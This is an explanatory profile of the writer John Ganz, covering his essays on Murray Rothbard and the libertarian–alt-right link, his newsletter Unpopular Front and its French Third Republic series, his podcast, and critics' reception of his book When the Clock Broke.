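# John Ganz: from digital media editor to writer on the history of the American right

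## Who is John Ganz, and how did he come to write about the American right?

John Ganz is an American essayist who writes about the history and ideas of the American right. He publishes the Substack newsletter Unpopular Front and wrote *When the Clock Broke* (2024), a bestselling history of American politics in the early 1990s. In February 2025 he became a monthly columnist on technology and right-wing politics for *The Nation*, a progressive magazine.

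### Painting, copywriting and Genius

Ganz wanted to be an artist. He grew up in Manhattan, attended the University of Michigan and studied painting in graduate school, as he told the critic Lauren Oyler in Interview's *Yeah, Motherfucker. I Do Have a Substack*. He said his paintings were not great and his work began to go well only when he accepted politics as his subject, though he still ranks journalism below art. He named among his models Ta-Nehisi Coates, who used to answer readers on a blog at The Atlantic, and Rick Perlstein and Garry Wills, who wrote books on American politics and culture for general readers.

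Ganz made his living as an editor and copywriter. He started his newsletter in early 2021 because he had lost what he called "a copywriting media job" and did not know how else to earn money. He did not name the employer, so it is unclear whether he meant Genius, where he had been an editor.

Genius began in 2009 as Rap Genius, a Brooklyn start-up whose website let users explain rap lyrics by attaching notes to particular lines. Around 2014, according to Digiday, the company dropped "Rap" from its name and extended the method to news and literature. Andrew Beaujon (2014) reported that the investor Marc Andreessen used the company's news site to annotate a 1994 memo announcing that the internet was coming to NPR. Benjamin Mullin (2016) described for the journalism institute Poynter how Washington Post journalists used the tool to comment on speeches and transcripts while leaving the original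 words in view. Genius also built an annotator for the open web. Users could highlight almost any sentence on any page and write beside it, but only people who switched the notes on would see them. The writer Ella Dawson objected in the Observer that authors had no way to report abusive notes, and Genius added a button for reporting them. *True genius*, in Editor & Publisher, recounts that the plan to "annotate the world" ended in a fire sale.

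The evidence shows only that Ganz was an editor at Genius. His exact title, dates and duties there are undocumented. One online profile says he is its executive editor, but the present tense is wrong and the title is doubtful. Liz Fosslien was executive editor of News Genius in May 2014, and the music critic Sasha Frere-Jones left The New Yorker to become executive editor of Genius in January 2015. CJR's *Genius and the splintering of arts journalism* (2015) treated Frere-Jones's appointment as a coup for the company.

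### Murray Rothbard and "Right-Wing Populism"

Ganz was writing about the right by February 2017, when he asked in the online magazine The Outline what Steve Bannon, then Donald Trump's chief strategist, had learned from Lenin. That year Perlstein argued in the New York Times Magazine that the right's marginal and half-crazy characters had mattered far more to its history than he had once thought. Ganz told Publishers Weekly that he took this as a research project. He already had a possible subject in the economist Murray Rothbard, whose 1992 article "Right-Wing Populism" he had come across.

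Rothbard (1926–1995) was a founding figure of modern American libertarianism, the view that individual liberty and private property should be protected from nearly all state power. He argued that each person owns himself and can come to own unclaimed parts of nature by working them, and that every other human right is at bottom a property right. Because taxation violates these rights, he concluded, the state has no legitimate place at all, and private firms should supply even courts and defence, a position called anarcho-capitalism. He reasoned from the same principles in *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982) that the law should not oblige parents to feed their children.

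He changed allies often. In the 1950s he moved in the circles of the novelist Ayn Rand and of William F. Buckley's National Review, and in the 1960s he courted the New Left. In the 1970s he helped found the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, with money from the Koch family. After breaking with Cato in the early 1980s, he joined Lew Rockwell, founder of the more radical Mises Institute. *100 Years of Murray Rothbard* (2026), a tribute in Reason, the main libertarian magazine, explains the changes as a search for whichever antiwar movement was strongest. In *The 2 Murrays and the Age of Pretend Anarchy* (2023), Jeet Heer sees them as tactical steps toward destroying the welfare state.

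With Rockwell, Rothbard promoted "paleolibertarianism", which combined free-market doctrine with cultural conservatism. It brought him close to the paleoconservatives, nationalists who opposed immigration, free trade and foreign wars. Their best-known figures were the columnist Pat Buchanan and the writer Samuel Francis. Reason's antiwar explanation accounts reasonably well for Rothbard's support for Buchanan's 1992 presidential campaign, but much less well for his enthusiasm for David Duke.

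Duke, a former leader of the Ku Klux Klan, had run for governor of Louisiana in 1991. He lost heavily to Edwin Edwards but won a majority of the white vote, and Rothbard's article drew a strategy from the result. Rothbard argued that libertarians had spent decades trying to convert intellectuals and had failed because intellectuals belonged to the ruling class and profited from it. He proposed going around them and telling the middle and working classes that big business, media elites and a "parasitic Underclass" were jointly looting them. This was plainly right-wing populism, which rallies "the people" against elites for nationalist or conservative ends. Rothbard's programme would cut taxes and welfare, abolish affirmative action and the "civil rights" structure behind it, and end foreign aid under the heading "America First". Although he wanted no state at all, his programme would also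 leave the police free to "administer instant punishment", subject to liability when they got it wrong.

Rothbard's admirers do not dispute the strategy. In *Rothbard Was Right* (2018), an old ally from the Libertarian Party remembers him calling for a "Redneck Caucus" around the time of the party's 1980 presidential campaign, and praises his foresight. But the strategy was a reversal for Rothbard, who had complained in a 1954 letter quoted by Reason that the right-wing masses "care little and know nothing about liberty or economics".

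In *What Happened in 1992 Anyway?*, a post on Unpopular Front, Ganz recalls believing that he had found the "ur-text of Trumpism". He sent the article to several writers and historians, but none took much interest.

### The Washington Post essay

In August 2017 members of the alt-right, a loose white nationalist movement that had become widely known around 2016, marched with torches in Charlottesville, Virginia. Profiles of the movement's leading figures repeatedly named Rothbard as an influence. The journalist Matt Lewis wrote of a "libertarian to alt-right pipeline". Nick Gillespie, an editor at Reason, denied that one existed, although Reason conceded that defending a business's right to refuse customers "clearly creates space" for the alt-right. At National Review, Michael Brendan Dougherty said the two overlapped because political fringes attract kooks.

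Ganz answered them in the Washington Post on September 19 with *Libertarians have more in common with the alt-right than they want you to think* (2017). He granted that some of the overlap was accidental, since both groups were outsiders. But he argued that prominent libertarians had also deliberately built ties with the racist right because they thought racial demagoguery was both useful and intellectually defensible. He first cited Rothbard's article on Duke. He then attributed to Rockwell a series of newsletters published on behalf of the libertarian politician Ron Paul, one of which called fear of Black men "hardly irrational". Finally, he cited Rothbard's disciple Hans-Hermann Hoppe, whose Property and Freedom Society had given a platform to the white nationalists Richard Spencer and Jared Taylor and to Peter Brimelow, founder of the anti-immigration site VDARE.

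After the history, Ganz made a philosophical argument in the essay. He wrote that libertarian principles rest on self-interest, which people define for themselves, and that the ban on "aggression" can also be defined to suit them. Chris Cantwell, a neo-Nazi who marched at Charlottesville and had read both Rothbard and Hoppe, could therefore present discrimination against Black people and Jews as the right of any property owner.

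This second argument is weaker than the first. Libertarianism does forbid force against people who have harmed nobody, and Reason's tribute condemns Hoppe on that ground for defending immigration restrictions. Rothbard himself had called such restrictions an "insoluble contradiction" for believers in free markets in 1970. A whites-only state would need a great deal of force, but Ganz's point holds for a whites-only shop, which would need none beyond the ordinary defence of property.

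Jazz Shaw, a columnist at the conservative site Hot Air, used nearly the same case in a reply, *People are still beating that "Libertarian to alt-right pipeline" drum (a rant)*. Shaw imagined two men at a whites-only lunch counter. One is a libertarian who thinks the government should leave the diner alone because the customers it turns away still need to eat, so somebody will open a rival that serves everyone. Some white diners will prefer the rival, he reasons, and the market will decide which business survives. The other man is a white supremacist who wants to eat in a room with no Black people. Both oppose a law against excluding Black customers, but for unrelated reasons. Shaw added that libertarians can side with liberals on gay marriage without becoming liberals.

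Ganz sent a response, which Shaw printed in full beneath the column. Ganz wrote that he had never meant to indict all libertarians, but that Shaw had passed over "a matter of historical fact". Rothbard had openly taken Joseph McCarthy's methods as his model and had called for an appeal to the masses "emotionally, even demagogically, over the heads of the Establishment". Ganz also thought the lunch counter example illustrated his own theory well. In his view, the libertarian sitting there has no strong argument, as a libertarian, against the beliefs of the man beside him. To that libertarian, racism is one option among many, perhaps a stupid one, and racists may even be useful allies.

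Shaw remarked, correctly, that he and Ganz were "debating two different points". Ganz is more convincing on the history, since no thought experiment about diners explains why Hoppe invited Spencer to speak. Shaw has a stronger case on the theory than the one he made. A libertarian can hold a doctrine about what the state may compel without treating it as a complete morality, and can despise segregation on other grounds. Ganz's complaint applies to those who treat liberty as the whole of political ethics, as Rothbard very nearly did.

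The British anti-racist group Hope not Hate took up the point about Cantwell in *Libertarianism and the Alternative Right* (2018), adding that some people may hold racist views before they read any libertarians, and choose libertarianism because it carries less stigma and supports much of what they already want. If so, the pipeline moves along people who were already racist, and biographies like Cantwell's cannot show whether someone was racist before entering it.

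### The Baffler profile and its critics

Later in 2017 Ganz wrote a longer profile of Rothbard for The Baffler, a left-wing magazine, calling him "the forgotten man". He presented Rothbard as a forerunner of Trump's politics, a claim that Heer found convincing, and treated the alliance with Buchanan and Duke as the outcome of ideas Rothbard had held all along. Critics replied that Ganz had given too little weight to Rothbard's New Left years and too much to his paleolibertarian ones. They also said he had shown only that alt-right figures read Rothbard, not that they took any ideas from him.

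Ganz's answer, *Murray Rothbard's Ontology and the Alt-Right*, is undated. It is now on Unpopular Front but may well be older than the newsletter. It covers the New Left only briefly. Ganz argues that Rothbard did not give up his views in those years but was trying to convert the left to the older, anti-statist right he had always admired, an aim he made public in a book he edited with the socialist Ronald Radosh.

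The main argument starts from natural hierarchy. In a 1970 essay, Rothbard wrote that people differ so much in ability and interest that elites are inevitable, and that it is sensible to accept "the universal necessity of leaders and followers". He thought a free society would let the natural elite rise. Ganz objects that if nature means whatever actually happens, then the people now on top also got there naturally, and Rothbard has no ground for calling them usurpers. The same problem arises in a 1974 essay, where Rothbard argued that if men have dominated every culture, this itself demonstrates their superiority. Ganz observes that by the same reasoning, the near-universal existence of states would prove that states are natural and superior, which conflicts with Rothbard's anarchism.

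Rothbard needed a way to distinguish deserved from undeserved success, and Ganz finds it in his idea of the parasite. In *The Ethics of Liberty*, Rothbard argues that human beings live by producing and exchanging, so anyone who seizes another's property lives against human nature, as a parasite on producers. The state's beneficiaries can then be both powerful and unnatural. Hoppe went further, writing that a person wholly unable to grasp the benefits of the division of labour belongs morally with the animals, whether harmless or dangerous. Ganz notes that the category is broad enough that anyone who campaigns for labour laws might count as living off producers. In a later piece for Unpopular Front, he traced the division between producers and parasites to John C. Calhoun, the pre-Civil War politician and defender of slavery.

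On Ganz's account, the alt-right keeps this structure and applies it to race. It holds that white men are the natural masters, that democracy and egalitarianism hold them down, and that the true order would return without them. Cantwell dismissed his critics as "products of the democratic state" who could not survive without it. His defence of discrimination by property owners closely follows a passage in Hoppe.

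The reply answers the charge that Ganz relied on Rothbard's last years well, because the main texts it uses on hierarchy date from 1970 and 1974. Reason's tribute still makes a version of that charge, saying that Rothbard barely touched on racial difference in a vast body of work and had publicly framed his views as anti-racist in the 1960s. Rothbard's explicit claims about race and intelligence do come late, in a review of *The Bell Curve* from 1994 or after. But Heer, drawing on the historian Quinn Slobodian, notes that Rothbard was already recommending racial separation to both Black and white radicals in the 1960s.

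The reply proves less about Rothbard's influence on the alt-right. The pattern of a natural order, a class of usurpers and a promised restoration is very old, and Ganz himself compares it to Social Darwinism, so the alt-right could have found it in many places. His only detailed example is Cantwell, whose language is closer to Hoppe's than to Rothbard's. Ganz has since written that almost all the white nationalists who became prominent after Trump's victory had started out as libertarians and credited Rothbard with their move to the right. That would strengthen the case considerably, but he gives no count.

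### "The Year the Clock Broke"

About a year after the profile, by Ganz's account, his editor at The Baffler, Chris Lehmann, asked him for a piece on right-wing populism in the early 1990s more broadly. Ganz told Publishers Weekly that while working on it he realised, "Oh, this was a movement", and that Rothbard and others had been trying to push the Republican Party where Trump eventually took it. The piece took its title from a January 1992 speech in which Rothbard promised to "break the clock of social democracy". David Bebnowski, a scholar of the paleo movement who cites Ganz's essay, quotes Rothbard exulting in the same speech that the radical right was "feistier than ever".

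*The Year the Clock Broke* (2018), which Ganz later expanded into *When the Clock Broke*, opens with Duke's loss in Louisiana and the disaffected Washington operatives who saw in his defeat a way to remake the country. It then follows Buchanan's challenge to President George H.W. Bush in the 1992 Republican primaries. Ganz compares Buchanan's results with Trump's in 2016. Buchanan took 37 percent in New Hampshire, where Trump won with 35, and just under 36 in Georgia, where Trump won with just under 39. The comparison is catchy but loose, because Buchanan was running against a sitting president and Trump against a crowded field.

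Ganz's stronger evidence is what the participants wrote and did at the time. *The Year the Clock Broke* quotes an article on Duke that Francis published in the magazine Chronicles in February 1992. Francis conceded that liberals were "dead right" to see Duke as the logical culmination of Ronald Reagan's conservatism. In his view, the inner meaning of that conservatism had little to do with economics and lay in the awakening of a people who faced dispossession and were starting to think about reversing it. Ganz also reports that Buchanan's North Carolina chairman served on the editorial advisory board of a Holocaust-denying journal, a connection the press missed during the campaign.

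## What is Unpopular Front, and how does it support his work?

Unpopular Front is a newsletter of history and political commentary that Ganz has published since January 2021 on Substack, where writers sell subscriptions directly to readers. He started it to earn money after losing his job, and he told Oyler in Interview that it became viable "over a couple of years". By late 2024, when he asked readers for support in *lets keep this going*, the newsletter was his main source of income. He explained that books and magazine articles did not pay as they used to.

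The name plays on the Popular Front, the French alliance of Radicals, Socialists and Communists formed in the 1930s to resist fascism. The newsletter's icon shows Dante holding up a book to the city of Florence. Ganz took it from the cover of *Renaissance Civic Humanism* without thinking much about its meaning. The historian Hans Baron used "civic humanism" for a movement of Florentine scholars who combined classical learning with active citizenship when the despots of Milan threatened their republic. After about four years of Unpopular Front, Ganz gave the name a more earnest meaning. He told readers that civic humanism was not a bad description of the tradition he was trying to carry on, and that it could probably never be the basis of a mass politics, so the title suited it.

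### The French Third Republic

The first posts appeared within weeks of January 6, 2021, when supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol. One of the earliest, *Gramscians vs. Sorelians*, was a political commentary criticizing leftists who wanted to find something admirable in the riot. Four days later Ganz began a historical series with *The Third Republic and Today*, which drew several parallels between the parliamentary regime that governed France from 1870 to 1940 and the contemporary United States. He argued that in both countries people blamed ethnic minorities for economic upheaval, and a radical right drew voters away from the democratic left.

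Ganz started with the Dreyfus affair. In 1894 a French court-martial convicted Captain Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish officer of the General Staff, of passing secrets to Germany. Dreyfus was innocent, and senior officers forged documents and protected the real spy rather than admit it. *The Dreyfus Affair* (Ganz, 2021) lists ten parts, all published by March 3, five weeks after the first. *From Republic to Reaction* covers France's odd alliance with tsarist Russia and the rise of antisemitism. *A Culture in Despair* describes the riots of 1898, when about 3,000 youths in Nantes smashed the windows of Jewish shops. The last part, *The End of the Affair*, covers the amnesty and the Socialists' quarrel over whether one of them should serve in a bourgeois government.

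A second series, which opens with *The End of the Sacred Union*, continues the story from after the First World War to February 6, 1934, when far-right leagues and military veterans tried to storm the Chamber of Deputies in Paris. Ganz then compared that riot with the one at the Capitol in *Feb 6 1934/Jan 6 2021*. The comparison had come up in emails with Robert Paxton, a historian of fascism, shortly after the Capitol riot. It appealed to Ganz because he already thought France offered better parallels than Weimar Germany or Italy. Americans know French history less well and are less quick to caricature it. The French far right also had to contend with a long democratic tradition, and historians still dispute whether "fascist" is the right word for it.

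Ganz found considerable similarities between the two crowds. Both attacked a legislature as it was recognising a new government, and both believed they were stopping a conspiracy. The French rioters thought the authorities had murdered Serge Stavisky, a swindler with friends in high office, to hide a scandal. Both crowds drew heavily on the middle classes and had sympathisers among the legislators inside.

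But Ganz writes nearly as much about the differences. In Paris, about 40,000 people rioted without getting into the chamber, yet the prime minister, Édouard Daladier, resigned. In Washington, between 500 and 800 people got inside the building, with far less effect on who governed. The French left responded with a general strike and a joint march of Socialists and Communists, while Americans held no mass demonstration.

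Sceptics of such comparisons often point out that the American far right lacks the mass organisations of the 1930s. By Ganz's figures, the French leagues together had perhaps 350,000 members, while the Oath Keepers, one of the main American militias, had 5,000 to 7,000. He replies that leaders in 1934 needed leaflets, rallies and paramilitary drill to assemble a crowd, whereas leaders today can do much of that organising through social media. This explains well how the Capitol crowd could gather, but is less convincing on whether such a crowd could keep up the pressure afterwards, as the leagues did in Paris. Ganz concedes that the American rioters had not become a constant presence in the cities.

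The series reached people outside the newsletter. In January 2022, Jacob Schulz and Quinta Jurecic interviewed Ganz for the legal and national security site Lawfare, in *What the French Third Republic Can Teach Us About January 6* (2022). When Roman Polanski's film about Dreyfus finally reached a New York cinema, Matthew Sitman and Sam Adler-Bell invited Ganz onto their podcast Know Your Enemy for the episode *An Officer and a Spy* (2025). They listed four of his posts from January and February 2021 among their sources.

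### How he builds a historical post

The second Dreyfus post, *The Century of Rubbish*, illustrates his method. It opens with a remark by the novelist Roger Martin du Gard that the century which began with the Revolution and ended with the Affair might be remembered as the century of rubbish. Ganz takes this literally, writing that the nineteenth century produced huge quantities of newspapers, receipts and official forms, much of which ended up as litter. He finds the same clutter in the century's novels, such as in Balzac's mildewed rooms and in a Flaubert character who fails as an art dealer and turns to making junky ceramics.

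Ganz then turns to a real wastepaper basket, at the German embassy in Paris. In September 1894 a cleaner there passed its contents to French intelligence, as she had often done before. They included a torn-up note which suggested that someone on the General Staff was selling artillery secrets. Apart from forgeries, the note was the only evidence against Dreyfus.

After introducing the case, Ganz goes back to 1870 to explain why suspicion fell on Dreyfus so quickly. That year, Prussia defeated France and the Second Empire collapsed. The new republic won its first military victory against its own people, when it suppressed the Paris Commune, and then made an enemy of the Catholic Church by introducing secular schools. Only the wish for revenge on Germany seemed able to unite the country, and that wish made the army almost sacred.

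Ganz then tells the story of General Boulanger, who in 1889 had followers on the reactionary right and the revolutionary left and seemed about to overthrow parliament. At the decisive moment, Boulanger went home to his mistress. He later fled to Belgium and, after she died, shot himself. Ganz tells this as melodrama, but makes the serious point that Boulanger's following was an early case of "reactionary populism". Ganz had been writing about this mix of right and left in America since his essays on Rothbard, but he does not mention America in the post and leaves readers to make the connection.

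The post ends with a preview of the next part and a list of four sources (three books and a journal article). Later posts have footnotes, also mostly to published histories. In *6 février 1934*, Ganz quotes several long paragraphs from William Shirer, an American reporter who watched the riot from a hotel balcony where a bullet killed the woman standing near him. Ganz selects and paces the material, and he picks out strange episodes that still bear on the argument, but these posts add no new evidence about France. In Unpopular Front's fifth Dreyfus post, a hypnotised peasant woman tells Dreyfus's brother that the judges had seen a secret file. Ganz then explains that the president of the republic had probably let the secret slip to the woman's doctor.

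### Readers and prices

Most posts are free. Paying readers can also comment and receive "Reading, Watching", weekly notes on what Ganz has been reading and watching. *An Officer and a Spy; Lichtenstein on Mike Davis*, from August 2025, ranges from Polanski's film to the Yugoslav writer Danilo Kiš on nationalism. *Hyperpolitics Reconsidered; "The Crisis in Culture;" Workout*, from September 20, 2026, quotes a hostile review of a book by the political writer Anton Jäger and returns to a Hannah Arendt essay that Ganz had reread for that week's main post. In the same notes, he again described the newsletter as his primary source of income.

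Ganz kept the monthly subscription price at $5 from the launch in 2021 until November 15, 2026, when it rose to $7. A year's subscription, which cost $55 in April 2026 according to Unpopular Front's *Tax-Day Terror*, now costs $70. He blamed inflation when he announced the increase in *Good News and Bad* (2026), and he let existing subscribers keep the old price for as long as they stay subscribed.

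Ganz's home page listed over 45,000 subscribers in August 2026, without separating paying from free subscribers. In late 2024, he had mentioned "a few thousand subscribers" and called the newsletter small by Substack's standards. He may have been counting only paying subscribers, so the two figures don't show how fast the readership grew.

Keeping most posts free lets strangers find and share his work, but it also obliges him to ask for money several times a year. He used to rely on Twitter for new readers. After the site became X, he told Unpopular Front readers that more than half of his paying subscribers had come from there, and that without them the newsletter would have been a paid hobby rather than a living. By then the platform was showing Substack links to fewer people, so he had to appeal directly to his free readers instead. In a 2025 Black Friday appeal, he suggested that people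 who object to giving Substack money buy his book or subscribe to his podcast, and said he was proud never to have taken a deal from the company.

### Writing without an editor

Ganz promotes the newsletter as independent. When he raised the price, he wrote that he has no publishers, editors or advertisers "breathing down my neck", which leaves him free to follow eccentric lines of inquiry. The Third Republic series supports this claim fairly well. Few magazines would have given a former copywriter ten instalments in five weeks to retell the Dreyfus affair, and the readers it attracted helped make the newsletter a living.

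He also acknowledges what he loses by working without an editor. He told Oyler that the copy-editing was "atrocious", that an editor would turn down three quarters of what he posts, and that working with a really good editor is part of a writer's creative process. The early posts do need an editor. The repeated "that seemed" in a sentence of *The Century of Rubbish* is harmless, but a fact-checker would probably have noticed that two posts on 1934 give different numbers for the people killed by police at a Communist demonstration on February 9, six in one post and four in the other.

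Ganz's income also depends on keeping his subscribers. Asked why he wrote so much, he said he feared that people would otherwise unsubscribe and he would make less money. In 2024 he guessed that he wrote about 3,000 words a week, which comes to some 150,000 a year, the length of a long book. He does not seem to find this a great burden, since he also said that writing came naturally to him and that "quantity is good".

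Editors have mattered more to his career than the advertising suggests. *When the Clock Broke* grew out of the essay that his editor at The Baffler asked him to write. The newsletter gives him somewhere to publish work that does not fit a magazine's needs or schedule. In September 2026 he told subscribers that he had taken so long to review Jäger's book that the magazine no longer wanted the review, and that he might post it himself.

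### The podcast and the magazines

In October 2021, while writing his book, Ganz began the film podcast Unclear and Present Danger with Jamelle Bouie, a columnist at The New York Times. The podcast is named after Tom Clancy's thriller *Clear and Present Danger*. In the first episode, *The Hunt for Red October*, released on October 27, Bouie and Ganz (2021) announced that they would watch the political thrillers of the 1990s and ask what these films revealed about the United States as the Cold War ended. They started with *The Hunt for Red October*, a submarine film based on another Clancy novel, because they considered it a model of the genre.

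The podcast, *Unclear and Present Danger*, covers much of the same ground as the book, though mostly from later in the decade. According to their episode notes, Bouie and Ganz reached the films of 1998 in 2026, including a television drama about a survivor of the Oklahoma City bombing. The drama barely addresses why Timothy McVeigh, a right-wing extremist, blew up a federal building. The hosts used the omission to discuss how Americans had fought over the meaning of the attack and then largely forgotten it. They called *Armageddon*, in which oil drillers save the world from an asteroid, the most right-wing film they had covered, because it treats scientists and bureaucrats as obstacles.

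New episodes come out roughly every two weeks. For $5 a month on Patreon, another subscription platform, listeners also get episodes on Cold War thrillers and a weekly politics discussion that began in 2025. Like the newsletter, the podcast offers its main product for free and extras to those who pay.

Ganz has kept writing for magazines while running the newsletter. In September 2021, eight months after it began, he reviewed Samuel Goldman's *After Nationalism* for the Catholic magazine Commonweal. In its July 2024 issue, Harper's published a personal essay by Ganz that drew on historical research. Ganz noted in *Type of Guy studies; MAGA misfit toys; Adorno on the Mangiones* (2024) that Bloomberg had put the essay on its "Jealousy List", an annual selection of articles its journalists wish they had published.

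*The Nation* announced Ganz's monthly column on February 13, 2025, along with columns by the law professor Zephyr Teachout and the critic David Klion, who had reviewed *When the Clock Broke* for the magazine. Ganz named his column "The Last Days of Discourse" after Whit Stillman's film *The Last Days of Disco*, which he described as about life at the end of an era. The first instalment was about the elitism of the tech oligarchs. The magazine's editor, D.D. Guttenplan, said he had first known Ganz "as a controversialist on the Internet" and had liked what he read. Ganz said he strongly believed that magazines help to create "a responsible public discourse".

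## What does When the Clock Broke argue, and how did reviewers judge it?

*When the Clock Broke*, which Farrar, Straus and Giroux published in 2024, covers roughly the presidency of George H.W. Bush, from 1989 to early 1993. Ganz argues that a recession, distrust of both parties and the end of the Cold War gave right-wing populists an opening. They lost, the economy recovered under Bill Clinton, and most people forgot about them. But the underlying troubles grew worse, and in 2016 Trump won with much the same politics.

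In *A Gripe or Two*, a reply to reviewers, Ganz summarized the book's argument as economic disintegration leading to political disintegration, and then to a "politics of national despair". He begins with the Reagan economy of the 1980s, which he thinks looked rich but ran on debt while secure jobs disappeared. He explains the political part with an idea from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who wrote of a "crisis of hegemony" when a ruling class fails in some great undertaking and the public stops believing its leaders. Ganz holds that the failed undertaking was Reaganism, including a costly victory in the Cold War that left Americans without a shared purpose. Voters then listened to outsiders who promised to fix the country by force of personality.

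### Rothbard's clock

The book's title comes from a speech Rothbard gave in January 1992 at the second annual meeting of the John Randolph Club, where paleoconservatives met their libertarian allies. The club was named after a Virginia planter and congressman who said he loved liberty and hated equality. Rothbard introduced the main speaker, Buchanan, who was then challenging Bush for the Republican nomination, as Aaron Timms recounts in The New Republic's *The Decade That Mangled the American Right*.

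Critics had often told the paleos that they could not turn back the clock. Rothbard answered that the fall of the Soviet Union proved it could be done. With Buchanan as leader, he said, they would break the clock of social democracy, the welfare state, Lyndon Johnson's Great Society and Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. He ended, "We shall repeal the twentieth century." According to Tom Scocca's review in Air Mail, Ganz quotes an audience member who remembered the crowd leaping up "ready to storm the capital".

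In Reason's *It Didn't Start With Trump*, the reviewer objects that nobody broke this clock, since the welfare state survived and Trump ran a government about as large as those before him. That is true, and it counts against treating Rothbard as the author of Trump's programme, as Ganz nearly did at first. It is a weaker objection to the book, which is mainly about a style of politics and the public's readiness for it. The reviewer concedes that Rothbard and his friends foresaw this better than other libertarians did.

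### From David Duke to the present

The book opens with Duke's rise in Louisiana because Ganz treats the state as an early case of what was coming elsewhere. He explained the choice to Nathan Robinson in *The Crackpots of the '90s Foreshadowed Our Political Moment*, a 2026 interview for Current Affairs. Louisiana depended on oil. High prices brought the state a boom in the 1970s, and the low prices of the 1980s, which helped most of the country, put it in a slump years before the national recession. Ganz points out that Huey Long, the Louisiana populist, had likewise risen there before the Depression gave him a national audience.

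To appeal to a wider public, Duke left the Klan, had plastic surgery and passed off his old racist remarks as satire. He won a seat in the Louisiana House of Representatives in 1989. The next year he lost a Senate race but took 59 percent of the white vote. In 1991 he eliminated the sitting Republican governor from the governor's race, then lost to Edwards by 24 points.

During that last campaign, Duke's opponents gathered a focus group of white, blue-collar swing voters and asked about an imaginary politician who had never worked, had evaded military service and taxes, and had paid a surgeon to improve his looks. The group found him disgusting. When they learned that the man described was Duke, they defended him, and one woman said that only dumb people pay taxes. Ganz concludes that Duke had a "strange power to make voters alter their opinions to fit him". Scocca notes in Air Mail that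 Trump later talked about his own taxes in the same way, and that Ganz leaves readers to notice the similarity.

Ganz then describes how Duke's message spread beyond Louisiana. The ABC programme Nightline warned viewers that Duke was a natural exploiter of television, then gave him half an hour of airtime. Buchanan used his newspaper column to advise Republicans to study Duke's "portfolio of winning issues" and adopt those that fitted the party's principles. Ganz told Robinson that Duke's speeches differ little from the way Vice President JD Vance now talks, and that Duke was more careful than Trump to avoid open racism.

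In *The Interregnum*, a mostly admiring review in The Lamp, the conservative writer Christopher Caldwell doubts that Duke mattered so much. He argues that Louisiana's two-round voting system rewards extremists and that by 1991 nearly everyone outside the Democratic left was denouncing welfare dependency and racial quotas. Andrew Busch adds in the Claremont Review of Books (2025) that Duke won only 2 percent of the vote in the 1992 Republican primaries. Ganz has good evidence for a link between Duke and Buchanan, because Buchanan argued in print for borrowing from Duke. The focus group provides some evidence about Trump, but supporters of many politicians excuse in their favourite what they would condemn in someone else.

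### Buchanan, Perot and the others

Buchanan is the closest match to Trump on policy. He named his campaign committee America First, complained that rich allies were living off American protection, and wanted the Army Corps of Engineers to build a wall on the Mexican border. Most people remember his speech at the August 1992 Republican convention for declaring a "religious and cultural war", but Caldwell thinks its real novelty was its sympathy for workers afraid of losing their jobs, whom other Republicans tended to ignore or mock.

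Samuel Francis supplied the theory, writing for "Middle American Radicals", mostly white and working-class people who felt exploited and distrusted authority. He wanted them to abandon free-market conservatism and use a powerful presidency to protect industry, keep out immigrants and break liberal elites' hold on culture. Ganz told Robinson that Francis had imagined Trumpism in advance.

Ross Perot, the Texas billionaire who ran as an independent, gets even more space than Buchanan. He had grown rich processing data for government welfare programmes, and became famous by insisting that Vietnam still held American prisoners. In 1982 he financed a private raid into Laos to find them, and its leader had to cross the Mekong in his underwear. Perot refused to give detailed policy positions because, he said, everybody has them and nobody implements them. He won about 19 percent of the vote, the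 best result for a candidate outside the two parties since Theodore Roosevelt in 1912. He also proposed "electronic town halls" in which citizens would register their opinions directly. Ganz saw only after finishing the book how much this resembled Elon Musk's use of Twitter to create an impression of mass support.

The chapters on the Los Angeles riots and Ruby Ridge are about the loss of authority in general. Ganz writes that Daryl Gates, the Los Angeles police chief, ran his department like an army and that its officers joked over the radio about beating Black and Mexican residents. The riots followed the beating of the motorist Rodney King and left 63 people dead. Bush sent in Marines, who arrived too late to do much. Buchanan then used the image of troops retaking the streets in his convention speech, and Ganz finds the same fantasy in Trump's talk of sending soldiers into cities.

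At Ruby Ridge in Idaho, federal agents besieged the cabin of Randy and Vicki Weaver, white separatists from Iowa, and Vicki was killed. Ganz traces the couple's path from the farm crisis of the 1980s through television preachers to Aryan Nations propaganda. He argues that the army, the churches and consumer life no longer offered them "a plausible story". In the Claremont Review of Books, Busch questions the Weavers' relevance, since there have always been extremists. Their case explains little about Trump, but it illustrates the middle step of Ganz's argument, in which hard times make people lose faith in everything official.

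The book's last long chapter is about New York, where the mob boss John Gotti became a folk hero during his trial for murder and racketeering. Ganz thinks people longed for a protector who stood above the law. On the final page, the architect Philip Johnson tells Trump he would make a good mafioso, and Trump agrees. Caldwell disagrees with Ganz and says that outside the mob, Gotti mattered only to the headline writers at the New York Post.

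### How he wrote it

Ganz has admitted that he wrote for general readers and kept the theory short because he wanted to sell some books. Trump appears only now and then in the book. Ganz told Robinson that this was partly an aesthetic decision and partly a matter of timing, because he began serious work in early 2021, when nobody knew whether Trump would return.

Ganz draws his detail from newspapers, speeches, memoirs and the small magazines of the right. Caldwell was impressed that he had pored over the Washington Times, where Francis worked, and had read the memoir of Sister Souljah. Clinton attacked Souljah, a rapper, in 1992 for a remark about killing white people, but Ganz found that her views on welfare were close to Clinton's. Ganz also checked an essay in which Rothbard praised the morals of a mafia don in *The Godfather*. Derek Robertson reports in the Washington Examiner's *How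 we became doomed to relive the '90s* that Rothbard misremembered the scene and added a racial slur that the character never uses.

Reviewers often compared the book with the work of Ganz's two models. David Klion (2024), in *Did the Early 1990s Break American Politics?*, calls it almost a sequel to Rick Perlstein's volumes on the conservative movement, which end with Reagan's election. Robertson thought the book deserved the jacket's comparison to Garry Wills, though he considers most such comparisons favours between friends.

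Ganz also wanted to correct how Americans remember the period. He told Robinson that once the economy improved, people dismissed the crisis as "a weird blip", and the country's "constant amnesia" let them ignore the warnings. He thinks historians can examine those years more calmly than the present because news moved more slowly then. He lets readers draw most of the parallels themselves, which makes the book livelier but leaves its main inference largely unargued.

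### Descent or resemblance?

Even friendly reviewers complained that the story stops in 1993. Klion wanted to know why it took another 23 years for these forces to win. Richard Beck said in the left-wing journal n+1 that Ganz never connected his characters to Trump.

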